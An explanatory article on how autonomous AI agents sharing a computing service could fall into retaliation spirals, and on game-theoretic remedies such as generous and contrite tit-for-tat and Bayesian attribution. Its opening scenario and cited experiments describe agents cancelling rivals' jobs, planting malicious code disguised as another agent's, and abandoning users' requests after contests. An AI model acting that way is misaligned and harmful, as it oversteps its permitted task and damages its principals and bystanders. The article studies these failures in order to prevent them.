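# Preventing retaliation spirals among autonomous AI agents

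## What a retaliation spiral is and how AI agents could enter one

A retaliation spiral is a series of harms in which each side responds to the other's last harm and neither stops, whether the harms stay level or grow. The usual examples are feuding families and rival states, but AI agents could enter one too. Suppose a retailer and a shipping firm rent time on the same computing service, and each has an AI agent that submits its jobs. Neither firm wants a conflict. One night the retailer's stock count fails halfway through because a disk is full. The retailer's agent sees in the log that the shipping firm's agent submitted forty large jobs in the same minute, and wrongly concludes that it crowded out the stock count on purpose. The retailer's agent has permission to cancel jobs in the shared queue, so it cancels all forty. This harm is real, and the shipping firm's agent can see who caused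 it, so it cancels the next stock count. By morning the retailer has no stock figures and the shipping firm has no delivery routes.

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal from someone, plans how to reach it, and deals with digital services, equipment and other agents over long periods without human intervention. This is roughly the definition Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva use in an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An agent's principal is the person, firm or state it acts for. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds that agents may hold private information and can affect one another just by changing a shared environment. Both features matter for the shared queue.

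Agents can crowd each other out of a shared service without meaning any harm. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Any agent in that run was harmed by the crowding and could have blamed many others for it.

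The stakes of a spiral depend on whom the agents act for. The SIPRI essay describes a hypothetical case in which one state has an agent that attacks networks and another has an agent that defends them. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further, and the defending agent learns that striking back works better than staying passive. The two drift into a "conflict spiral" of cyberattacks with real-world consequences, which can happen without any misunderstanding between them.

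*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses "conflict" broadly. When parties' interests partly clash and partly coincide, the term covers any outcome that could be improved for one party without making another worse off. The quarrel over the queue qualifies, since both firms would have done better if their agents had left each other's jobs alone.

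### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study this kind of exchange with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. On the shared queue, cooperating means leaving the other agent's jobs alone, and defecting means cancelling them and using the freed capacity. The table gives the usual payoffs, with player A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
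|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 5 is the temptation to defect, the 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, the 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and the 0 is the sucker's payoff, which goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects. In a single round, defecting always scores higher than cooperating, with 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So two players who each choose the higher-scoring move get 1 each when they could have had 3. The definition of the game also requires that two rounds of mutual cooperation (6 points here) give a player more than one round of exploiting the other and one of being exploited (5 points), so that players can't do as well by taking turns defecting.

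Repeating the game changes the calculation, because a player who defects in one round can expect the other to respond in the next. The model does not fit disputes in which cancelling the other agent's jobs frees no useful capacity, because an agent that retaliates then loses something and gains nothing.

Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. It became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on the first. Fourteen programs, mostly from experts in game theory, each played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry, and it won. Axelrod then circulated the results and ran a second tournament with sixty-two entries,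 which tit-for-tat also won.

Axelrod argued that tit-for-tat succeeded because it is nice (it never defects first), retaliatory, forgiving (it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does) and clear enough for others to predict (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*). Many readers took this as general advice for handling conflict.

The advice to play tit-for-tat went further than the evidence supported. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the scores from Axelrod's first tournament to replay it in a different format, with three groups of five programs and a final among the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit-for-tat won 11 percent of the tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30 percent. In a later tournament that closely copied Axelrod's set-up, tit-for-tat finished fourteenth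 of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The original tournaments have a more basic limit as evidence about retaliation spirals, because they had no noise, meaning errors in what players do, see or conclude. Tit-for-tat did win again when Axelrod (1984), in *The evolution of cooperation*, reran the first tournament with a 1 percent chance of misperceiving the other player's last move. But a strategy can win against a mixed field and still do badly against a copy of itself, and Axelrod (2001), in *Tit-for-tat Strategies*, calls tit-for-tat "overly sensitive to misunderstanding or misimplementation."

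### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

The run below comes from *Include noise*, a page in the documentation for Axelrod, a software library that simulates these tournaments. Both players use tit-for-tat. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the points follow from the payoffs above.

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | C | C | 3, 3 | Each copies the other's cooperation |
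| 4 | D | C | 5, 0 | A was due to cooperate, but noise flips the move |
| 5 | C | D | 0, 5 | B copies A's defection, A copies B's cooperation |
| 6 | D | C | 5, 0 | The same, with the roles reversed |
| 7 | C | D | 0, 5 | Reversed again |
| 8 | D | D | 1, 1 | B was due to cooperate, but noise flips the move |
| 9 onwards | D | D | 1, 1 | Each copies the other's defection |

After round 4, player A always follows its rule, and B breaks it only once, in round 8. Between those rounds, the players take turns retaliating because of a single mistake, and without another mistake they would continue forever. With these payoffs, the alternation lowers each player's average only modestly, from 3 points a round under cooperation to 2.5. The second mistake does far more damage because it reduces both players to 1 point a round.

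A second mistake could also have ended the retaliation. In every alternating round, one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. Chance determines whether the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, which leaves both defecting, as in round 8, or the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, after which both keep cooperating. Once both are defecting, a single mistake only returns them to alternation, and they need another mistake, by the player due to defect, to restore cooperation.

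Something close to this happened in Axelrod's first tournament, without any noise. A program called Joss played tit-for-tat, except that it defected 10 percent of the time after the other player cooperated. In the match against tit-for-tat that Axelrod describes, Joss did this on the sixth move, and the two then alternated, with Joss defecting on even moves and tit-for-tat on odd ones. In the tournament scores that Rapoport and colleagues reprint, tit-for-tat got 225 points and Joss 230 over 200 rounds. Steady alternation would have given each about 500 points and steady mutual defection 200, so they must have spent most rounds in mutual defection.

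All this assumes that the players move at the same time. Agents on a shared queue would more likely take turns, with one acting and the other reading the log before responding. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) points out that tit-for-tat does worse when players take turns. After a single accidental defection, each move copies the defection before it, so both players receive the mutual-defection payoff from then on.

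### Three kinds of error

"Noise" covers several kinds of error. Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, distinguishes errors in carrying out a move from errors in perceiving one. For agents on shared systems, blaming the wrong party should be treated as a third kind.

In an execution error, an agent does something other than what it intended, and knows it. For example, the retailer's agent means to cancel its own stuck job, but the pattern it types also matches one of the shipping firm's jobs. The command's output lists both cancellations, so the agent can admit the mistake, repair the damage, or accept a punishment without retaliating.

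In a perception error, an agent misreads what the other side did, and the other side may not know about the mistake. Suppose the shipping firm's job is running normally, but a status request times out and the firm's agent records the job as cancelled, then retaliates against the retailer's agent. The retailer's agent has done nothing and finds nothing in its own records to explain the retaliation, so it sees an unprovoked attack, and each side now has an honest account in which the other started the conflict.

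Ioannou also allows for players who misperceive their own moves. An AI agent could misperceive its own move if it cancelled a job, lost that step from its working memory and later denied having cancelled it. To an observer, this would look like an execution error, but the agent would not know it had anything to put right.

In an attribution error, as in the opening example, the harm is real but the agent blames the wrong party, or blames someone for an accident. The two-player game cannot properly represent this because it contains only the other player, while in a real shared system a third party or a full disk could also have caused the harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that when several learning agents act in a complex environment, it can be unclear whose action caused a good or bad result. An agent can also identify the right party but get the motive wrong. When Anthropic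 gave agents clashing instructions in an experiment, every model tested soon assumed that the others were impeding it on purpose.

### How software agents differ from feuding people

The differences between AI agents and people give some reasons to expect retaliation spirals and some reasons not to, but none of these reasons measures how often spirals occur.

Because AI agents act quickly, two of them can trade hundreds of retaliatory cancellations before anyone at either firm has looked at a screen, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that delegation to agents could raise both the speed and the scale of conflict. SIPRI cites the "flash crash" of 2010, in which escalating interactions between trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute collapse in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. The crash is evidence only about speed, since nothing suggests that the algorithms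 were punishing one another. The same speed could in principle let agents ask for an explanation and get one within a second. They might not do so, because although talking usually takes people less effort than acting, Anthropic observes that passing on context takes an agent about as much effort as acting on it.

Thousands of agents may run on one model, and they may behave alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate working copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If a model tends to retaliate on thin evidence, every agent built on it probably will too, leaving no calmer agents to restrain the others. But a developer who corrects the tendency in the model corrects it in all of those agents, and agents that share a model may be better able to predict each other. Agents from different firms will be less alike than the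 ones in these experiments, because they will have different instructions and often different developers.

Software can log every action with a time and an author. A complete log, open to both sides, would quickly clear up many perception and attribution errors. But each firm may see only its own part, and a log can show that a job stopped without showing who stopped it. The recorded author may also be false. Agents in Anthropic's experiment with clashing instructions deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's, and in a dispute between firms a similar disguise would direct the retaliation at a bystander.

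Forged names and disposable agents also weaken deterrence. If a principal can replace an agent overnight, punishing that agent deters no one. Anthropic writes that agents arrive with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Their principals have reputations and can go to court, but lawsuits move more slowly than agents act.

AI agents lack much of what keeps human feuds going, since they have no dead relatives to avenge and no reason to fear being killed next. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes a related argument for optimism, that suitably robust AI systems might make fewer of the errors of judgement that worsen human conflicts because they can take in more information, consider more outcomes and state their uncertainty accurately. The trace above is a reason not to rely on this too heavily, because two copies of tit-for-tat can retaliate indefinitely without feeling anything.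 The absence of fear may also remove a restraint, since fear is one of the things that makes people stop retaliating.

Finally, the harm from lost stock counts and late deliveries falls on the two firms, and an agent instructed only to get its jobs through has no reason to consider it. Settling a dispute can also harm a principal. Anthropic saw agents settle some disputes with a contest, after which the losing agents dropped what their users had asked for. Unlike clans in a feud, the firms can switch off their agents and telephone each other, provided that somebody notices in time.

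## Theory: how one error spreads and how forgiveness stops it

After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players retaliate in turn until another mistake interrupts them. Real agents would keep making mistakes, so the relevant measure is the pair's average payoff over a long run. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat's performance drops sharply however rare the mistakes are, and that some unconditional generosity can restore it. A short calculation gives both results.

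### Why rare errors do so much damage

Suppose noise flips each player's intended move with probability e. After any round the pair is in one of four states: both cooperated (CC), only A did (CD), only B did (DC), or neither did (DD). Under tit-for-tat, the probabilities for the next round depend only on the current state, so the sequence of states is a Markov chain. The table gives the probability of moving from the state on the left to the state at the top.

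| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | (1−e)² | e(1−e) | e(1−e) | e² |
| **CD** | e(1−e) | e² | (1−e)² | e(1−e) |
| **DC** | e(1−e) | (1−e)² | e² | e(1−e) |
| **DD** | e² | e(1−e) | e(1−e) | (1−e)² |

Each row adds up to 1 because the pair must be in one of the four states next round. Each column also adds up to 1, so if the four states are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. Noise can take the pair from any state to any other, so the chain approaches this even split wherever it starts. In the long run each player cooperates half the time and earns (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round instead of 3, no better than if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same formula.

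The error rate affects how fast the pair reaches the long-run result but not the result itself, because only mistakes start or end a run of retaliation. If both players begin by cooperating and e is the error rate, the chance that a player cooperates t rounds later is ½ + ½(1−2e)^t. With a 1 percent error rate, that chance falls to 75 percent after about 34 rounds. With a 0.1 percent error rate, it takes about 346 rounds, which is under six minutes for agents that exchange a move every second.

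The even split assumes that noise turns cooperation into defection as often as it turns defection into cooperation. Errors between agents probably produce defection more often, because a timeout can make a running job look cancelled and few faults do the reverse. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) gives a formula for tit-for-tat's payoff against a near-copy of itself when the two kinds of mistake have different rates. If mistaken defection is nine times as likely as mistaken cooperation, the formula gives 1.29 points a round, and the players cooperate only a tenth of the time.

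### Generosity

A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it cooperates anyway with probability g. To find how often two such players cooperate, call the long-run cooperation rate q. A player intends to cooperate if the other has just cooperated (probability q), or if the other has defected and the player lets it go (probability (1−q)g). Noise then flips some of these intentions, so

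q = (1−2e)[q + (1−q)g] + e.

Solving for q gives

q = [(1−2e)g + e] / [1 − (1−2e)(1−g)].

With an error rate of 5 percent and generosity of 1/3, the numerator is 0.35 and the denominator is 0.4, so q = 0.875. The next table gives cooperation rates for several combinations, with points per round in brackets.

| Error rate | g = 0 | g = 0.1 | g = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% (2.25) | 92% (2.91) | 97% (2.97) |
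| 5% | 50% (2.25) | 74% (2.67) | 87.5% (2.86) |
| 20% | 50% (2.25) | 57% (2.38) | 67% (2.56) |

The share of defections, 1 − q, simplifies to e/[g + 2e(1−g)]. Without generosity, g is 0 and the share is one half, whatever the error rate. With generosity, retaliation can end without another mistake. When errors are rare, a defection and the retaliation it sets off last about 1/g moves on average, or about three moves if g is 1/3.

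Generosity also works when neither side knows who was at fault, because a player who forgives a third of all defections will forgive some accidents, some misreadings and some deliberate harms. It is much less effective at high error rates, as the bottom row of the table shows, and raising g further carries its own risk.

### How much generosity is safe

If an agent forgives too readily, the other side does better by defecting. Let T, R, P and S stand for the temptation, reward, mutual-defection and sucker's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0). The largest safe generosity is the smaller of

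1 − (T−R)/(R−S) and (R−P)/(T−P).

The expression 1 − (T−R)/(R−S) comes from comparing what a player gains and loses by defecting once and then cooperating again. The player gains T − R, or 2 points, from the defection. The other player retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − g, in which case the defector gets S instead of R and loses 3 points. Defecting brings no net gain on average as long as 2 is no more than 3(1−g), which means that g can be at most 1/3.

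The other expression, (R−P)/(T−P), comes from a player who always defects. This player gets T when the generous player forgives a defection and P otherwise, for an average of 5g + 1(1−g). That average is no higher than the 3 points from mutual cooperation when g is at most 1/2. With the usual payoffs, the first expression's limit of 1/3 is therefore the stricter one. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* derives both limits for small error rates, but uses a near-copy of tit-for-tat instead of the player who defects once in the argument above.

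A forgiveness rate of about one third also emerged in a simulation that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992 and that Grim (1996) summarises. They started with 99 randomly chosen strategies, each of which responded only to the other player's last move, and added one that was almost tit-for-tat. In each generation, the strategies that scored well became more common. Players close to constant defection spread first. The near-copy of tit-for-tat, a strict retaliator, then displaced them, which let a generous strategy take over much later. This was the strategy in the sample closest to forgiving a third of defections.

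The limit of 1/3 depends on these payoffs. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 5.5, the limit falls to 1/6, and if the temptation payoff drops to 3.5, the limit rises to 0.8. An agent on a shared queue will rarely know what a cancelled job was worth to the other side, so it can't calculate its limit precisely.

### Contrition

A generous strategy still punishes some errors and forgives some deliberate harms. Contrition avoids both problems where it works, because the player who made the mistake puts it right. The economist Robert Sugden proposed contrite tit-for-tat in 1986, and Robert Boyd analysed it in 1989.

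The strategy keeps track of each player's standing, which is good or bad. In Boerlijst and colleagues' version, cooperating always puts a player in good standing. A player in good standing keeps it when defecting against a player in bad standing. Any other defection puts the player in bad standing. A contrite player defects only when its own standing is good and the other's is bad.

Suppose A and B both play this way and A defects by accident. A gets 5 points and loses its good standing, and B gets 0. In the next round B defects, as the rule permits, and A cooperates, so B gets 5 and A gets 0. A is now back in good standing, and both cooperate from then on. Over the two rounds each player gets 5 points instead of 6, so the punishment has fully made up B's loss relative to A.

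A player who defects on purpose gains nothing from this. If it accepts the punishment, it ends up one point worse off than if it had not defected, and if it doesn't, the other player keeps defecting. Boerlijst and colleagues also ran simulations that began with populations of constant defectors and introduced new strategies at random. With a temptation of 5.5, 79 of 100 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it, and with a temptation of 3.5, 71 did. These simulations included only execution errors, which contrition handles well.

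Contrition fails when a player misperceives a move. In the run below, both players are contrite, and in round 2 B misreads A's cooperation as a defection. The moves follow a trace by Boerlijst and colleagues.

| Round | A | B | What A believes | What B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | Both cooperated | Both cooperated |
| 2 | C | C | Both cooperated | A defected without cause |
| 3 | C | D | B defected without cause | B punished A, and A accepted it |
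| 4 | D | C | A punished B, and B accepted it | A defected without cause |
| 5 | C | D | B defected without cause | B punished A, and A accepted it |

The players now alternate as two tit-for-tat players would, averaging 2.5 points a round. Each mistakes the other's ordinary cooperation for an admission of guilt, and is then surprised when the other defects again. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, an article on cooperation between parties with conflicting accounts of the past, describes the same impasse, in which nobody apologises because each side thinks the other should. It adds that most formal theories of cooperation assume, usually implicitly, that both sides know the same history.

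Contrition also doesn't correct the mistakes of a player who isn't contrite. If plain tit-for-tat defects by accident against contrite tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting until another error stops them.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

A player using win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov) repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs (5 or 3) and switches if it earned 1 or 0.

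If A defects by accident against another such player, A gets 5 points and B gets 0. A defects again because it scored well, while B switches to defection. Both then get 1 point, which is low enough to make both switch back to cooperation. The strategy corrects a misreading in the same way, because the players don't need to agree on who was to blame. If B wrongly believes that A defected, B defects in the next round, both defect in the round after that, and then both cooperate.

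The repair is less fair than under contrition. Over the two disrupted rounds, A gets 6 points, the same as it would have had without the mistake, and B gets 1.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, count win-stay, lose-shift's exploitation of unconditional cooperators as an advantage. It stops these cooperators from spreading through a population and attracting defectors. The same property is worrying in an AI agent, because an agent that accidentally cancelled a passive party's jobs and gained capacity as a result would keep cancelling them.

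Win-stay, lose-shift is weak against constant defectors. It returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection, so with the usual payoffs the defector gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, for an average of 3. Mutual cooperation also yields 3 per round, but the defector gets the larger payoff first, so constant defection against this strategy beats cooperation whenever there is any chance that the game will end.

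The table sets out which errors each strategy repairs when it plays a copy of itself.

| Strategy | Execution error | Perception error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | No | No | One error can echo indefinitely |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Yes, after a random delay | Yes, after a random delay | Pays for some deliberate defections |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Yes, within two rounds | No | Needs an agreed history |
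| Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes, within two rounds | Yes, within three rounds | Constant defectors exploit it |

Boerlijst and colleagues also describe a variant called Prudent Pavlov, which replaces the rules about standing with simpler ones and withstands both kinds of error.

### Tournaments with noise

An agent can't count on meeting copies of itself, and tournaments show how these strategies do against others. Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod published the results of one in 1995, in a paper Axelrod later reprinted in *The Complexity of Cooperation*. They tested four new strategies against the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament, and gave every intended move a 1 percent chance of coming out as its opposite. Matches averaged 151 moves, and Wu and Axelrod averaged the scores over twenty repetitions of the whole tournament.

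| New strategy | Result against the 63 programs |
|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 0.1) | Better than all 63 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Better than all but 5 |
| Generous win-stay, lose-shift | Worse than 48 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Worse than 55 |

Generous and contrite tit-for-tat both did well at noise levels from 0.1 to 10 percent. Generous tit-for-tat did slightly better at the lower levels, and contrite tit-for-tat did slightly better above 1 percent.

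Wu and Axelrod next let successful strategies become more common over 2,000 generations, starting with equal shares of all 67. Contrite tit-for-tat was in the lead by generation 1,000 and made up 97 percent of the population at the end. Generous tit-for-tat did well early on and then faded. Both versions of win-stay, lose-shift had fallen below one in a million by generation 100. Wu and Axelrod argue that generosity corrects anyone's errors, while contrition corrects only one's own. Forgiving other players' mistakes is therefore necessary in a population that hasn't adapted to noise, but contrition is enough once most players correct their own.

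This suggests that AI agents should be contrite with agents of the same design and generous towards strangers. But the noise in Wu and Axelrod's tournament consisted of execution errors, so contrition's win there is not evidence that it works in disputes where the sides interpret events differently.

Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a tournament to find strategies that cope with noise. The effective ones were generally generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did. Tit-for-tat, which is strictly reciprocal, did rather poorly.

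Any such ranking depends on which other strategies enter. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the tournament's surviving code and repeated the tournament 25,000 times without noise. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the repetitions, but the paper concludes that the original field was especially favourable to it. Wu and Axelrod used the same field, so it may have favoured variants of tit-for-tat in their study too. A program by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent of the repetitions. It behaves much like tit-for-tat but has extra rules for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation.

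A much larger comparison supports leniency, which means waiting for more than one defection before punishing. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) ranked 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments with different entrants. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, came second in the noisy tournaments. Two lenient players ignore an isolated error. With a 1 percent error rate, a given player errs twice in a row about once in 10,000 rounds.

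However, no strategy dominated under noise. Tit-for-two-tats typically finished about a fifth of the way down the field, while the second-ranked strategy in noise-free tournaments typically finished about 1 percent of the way down. The leading group in noisy tournaments included a program that repeats a cycle of five cooperations and one defection whatever the other player does, so a strategy can do well in these tournaments without being good at ending retaliation.

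### Punishments of fixed length

The strategies so far respond to one move at a time, but players can also agree in advance how long a punishment will last. In the standard model, published by Edward Green and Robert Porter in 1984, firms in a cartel agree to restrict their output. No firm sees what the others produce, but they all see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak. When the price drops below an agreed level, every firm produces freely for a fixed number of periods, and then all go back to restricting output. This is called public monitoring because every firm sees the same imperfect signal, so they all know when the punishment starts and ends.

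The same scheme works in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two firms on the shared queue can both see a reading of total throughput. The reading is low 5 percent of the time when both agents cooperate and 60 percent of the time when one defects. After a low reading, both agents defect for two rounds, then resume cooperation. An agent that defects during a cooperative phase gains 2 points but raises the chance of punishment by 55 percentage points. Counting the punishment rounds, each agent averages 2.82 points a round, so it loses about 3.64 points over two rounds at 1 point each. Multiplying that loss by 0.55 gives an expected loss of about 2 points, just enough to cancel the gain.

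A less informative signal calls for longer punishments. If a defection produces a low reading only 30 percent of the time, the agents need five rounds of punishment, and their average falls to 2.60. If it produces one only 10 percent of the time, no fixed length is enough. (These figures assume that the players care about later rounds as much as the present one.)

When both players follow such a scheme, neither ever cheats, and both know it. Every punishment follows an accident, but they still have to carry it out, because each would gain by defecting if they let low readings pass. Deterrence in this model therefore requires some retaliation against innocent parties, and the agreed length keeps that retaliation from becoming a spiral. Players in the cartel model also punish everyone at once, so they never have to identify a culprit, which requires a separate theory.

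### When each side sees something different

Under private monitoring, each agent sees only its own signal, so the two have no common signal for starting the agreed punishment. Suppose only the retailer's agent gets a low reading. If it starts the two-round punishment, the shipping firm's agent sees what looks like an unprovoked defection and starts its own punishment. One agent may then still be punishing after the other has gone back to cooperating.

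Incentives are also a problem. If the retailer's agent expects the shipping firm's agent to cooperate, it should put a low reading down to bad luck and realise that the other agent probably doesn't know about it. Punishing would then start a conflict for no reason, so the agent would rather let the reading go. But if it lets every low reading go, the shipping firm's agent can defect without being punished. Each agent also has to guess what the other has seen, and what the other thinks it has seen, and these guesses get more complicated every round.

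In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, showed that communication can restore cooperation in many such games. The players announce what they saw, which gives them a shared record on which to base punishments. But a player might lie, either by denying that it saw a bad signal or by inventing one. In the solutions, a player's report affects other players but not its own payoff, so it gains nothing by lying. Reporting only occasionally also helps, because a punishment can then depend on many observations, and a single mistaken one has little effect. The results are more general with three or more players, because players outside a dispute can report on it.

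Agents could exchange reports far more easily than firms in a cartel, and could attach their logs. But the proofs assume that players understand the scheme and have worked out that they lose nothing by being honest. Two agents that meet for the first time on a shared queue would have no such scheme.

### Games with a deadline

All of these strategies rely on future rounds in which to reward or punish. In many tasks, however, only the position at a deadline counts. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studies a model of this kind. Two players choose actions at the start and can change them only at random moments before the deadline. The payoffs depend only on the actions in place at the deadline. The paper's examples include online auctions and the orders that traders submit before a stock market opens.

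If chances to revise come once an hour on average, the probability that none will come in the remaining t hours is e^(−t), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not an error rate. An action chosen three hours before the deadline has a 5 percent chance of being final, and one chosen fifteen minutes before has a 78 percent chance. Agents are therefore more tempted to defect as the deadline approaches, and there is less time left to punish them if they do.

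The earlier strategies for these games were all variants of grim trigger, in which players never cooperate again after any deviation. Hao and colleagues propose limited retaliation instead. Their strategy has a cooperative plan, which sets an action for every moment, and a number k between 0 and 1. If anyone departs from the plan with t hours left, both players defect whenever they can revise during the next k × t hours, then return to the plan. With k at 0.2, a deviation ten hours before the deadline leads to two hours of retaliation, and one an hour before leads to twelve minutes. The plan starts with full cooperation and becomes less cooperative as the deadline approaches, so that at each moment a player would gain less by deviating than they would lose from the retaliation.

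In the paper's simulations of a prisoner's dilemma and of two competing producers, limited retaliation was more robust than grim trigger. Grim trigger is easy to beat on this measure, because it can't recover from even one error. Limited retaliation also requires both players to start and stop retaliating together, so they must agree that a deviation took place and when. If one of them misread what happened, it would cause the same trouble as in the cartel model.

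### When forgiveness invites exploitation

In 1988 Axelrod had a Soviet strategist and an American security specialist play a noisy prisoner's dilemma, in which each intended move had a one-in-six chance of being switched to the other one. The American defected six times in nine moves. The Soviet player attributed most of these defections to noise, but she was deliberately exploiting the generosity she expected from him, and she won by 25 points to 15. Axelrod calculates in *The Complexity of Cooperation* that if both had played contrite tit-for-tat, she would have scored 27 and he 22, so both would have done better.

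The theory gives fairly definite conditions under which forgiveness has this effect, though one game proves little about how people behave. Generosity above the limit gives the other side a reason to defect, and the limit is lower when the relationship may end soon, because the punishment for a single defection may never come. If the chance of another round is w, the limit falls from 1 − (T−R)/(R−S) to 1 − (T−R)/[w(R−S)]. With the usual payoffs and a 90 percent chance of another round, the largest safe generosity is about 0.26 instead of 0.33. If the chance is two in three or lower, no generosity is safe. In theory, an agent that expects never to meet the other side again has no reason to take its retaliation or forgiveness into account.

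Predictable forgiveness is also easier to exploit. Against tit-for-two-tats, a player that alternates between defection and cooperation never triggers retaliation, and it averages 4 points a round while its victim averages 1.5. If forgiveness is equally frequent but random, an exploiter can't predict which defections will be forgiven.

Even safe generosity can lose points to an agent that always defects. Generosity is safe when the other side would do better by cooperating, but this matters only if the other side responds to incentives. A faulty or malicious agent that always defects against a player with generosity of 1/3 gets about 2.33 points a round, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating, and may keep defecting anyway. The forgiving player gets about 0.67 points a round, while plain tit-for-tat would get 1.

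A player can limit this loss by checking whether noise could explain its partner's defections. With a 5 percent error rate, two players with generosity of 1/3 should each defect in about 5 of every 40 rounds, so errors alone don't explain a partner who defects in 20. According to Knight and colleagues, Borufsen's program reviewed the other player's cooperation rate every 25 moves and switched to defection if that player seemed to be moving at random or defecting most of the time.

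## Theory: retaliation when the culprit is uncertain

When an agent is harmed on a shared system, the cause may be a rival, an accident or a third party, who may have planted evidence against someone else. The agent therefore needs to estimate how likely each explanation is before it decides whether to retaliate.

### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

Suppose the retailer's stock count fails again. Based on past failures, the retailer's agent assigns a probability of 0.10 to sabotage by the shipping firm's agent, 0.05 to sabotage by a third party trying to frame the shipping firm, and 0.85 to an accident. It then finds log entries that point to the shipping firm's agent. To update by Bayes' rule, the retailer's agent multiplies each starting probability by the chance of finding such entries if that explanation is true, then divides each product by the sum of the three products.

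| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of such entries | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shipping firm's agent did it | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.0800 | 56% |
| A third party framed it | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.0200 | 14% |
| Accident | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.0425 | 30% |

The shipping firm's agent is now the most likely culprit, but if the retailer's agent retaliates whenever it sees this evidence, it will punish an innocent party about 44 percent of the time. The entries are 16 times as likely after sabotage by the shipping firm's agent as after an accident, but accidents were 8.5 times as common as such sabotage before the entries were considered.

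A second clue can change the result a lot. The next table starts from the 56 percent above and adds one clue at a time.

| Second clue | Chance if guilty | Chance if framed | Chance if accident | New probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network records trace the command to the shipping firm's computers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| The disk had free space | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 73% |
| The disk was full | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 18% |
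| A dashboard shows the same log entries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 56% |

The network records help most because they would be hard for a third party to forge. Free space on the disk makes an accident less likely but doesn't distinguish the shipping firm from someone framing it, so the probability of framing also rises, from 14 to 18 percent.

The dashboard adds no evidence because it copies the log. If the agent mistook it for independent evidence as reliable as the log, it would put the probability of guilt at 86 percent. Groups of agents could easily make this mistake. If ten agents read the same log and all blame the shipping firm, the group might count ten pieces of evidence when it has only one.

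The starting probabilities matter as much as the clues. Suppose an earlier quarrel made the retailer's agent raise its starting probability that the shipping firm is the culprit from 10 to 30 percent, and lower the probability of an accident by the same amount. The original log entries alone would then raise the shipping firm's probability to 82 percent. Suspicion left over from one dispute can therefore lead an agent to treat the next accident as grounds for retaliation.

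### Deterrence with several suspects

How a victim assigns blame also affects who attacks it in future. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model this in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, with one defender and several potential attackers. They had cyberattacks between states in mind, but a computing service with several customers has much the same structure.

At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, representing all the defender's evidence about the incident, and chooses whether to retaliate and against whom. The signal can indicate an attack when there was none (a false alarm), miss a real attack (a detection failure) or point to the wrong attacker (misidentification).

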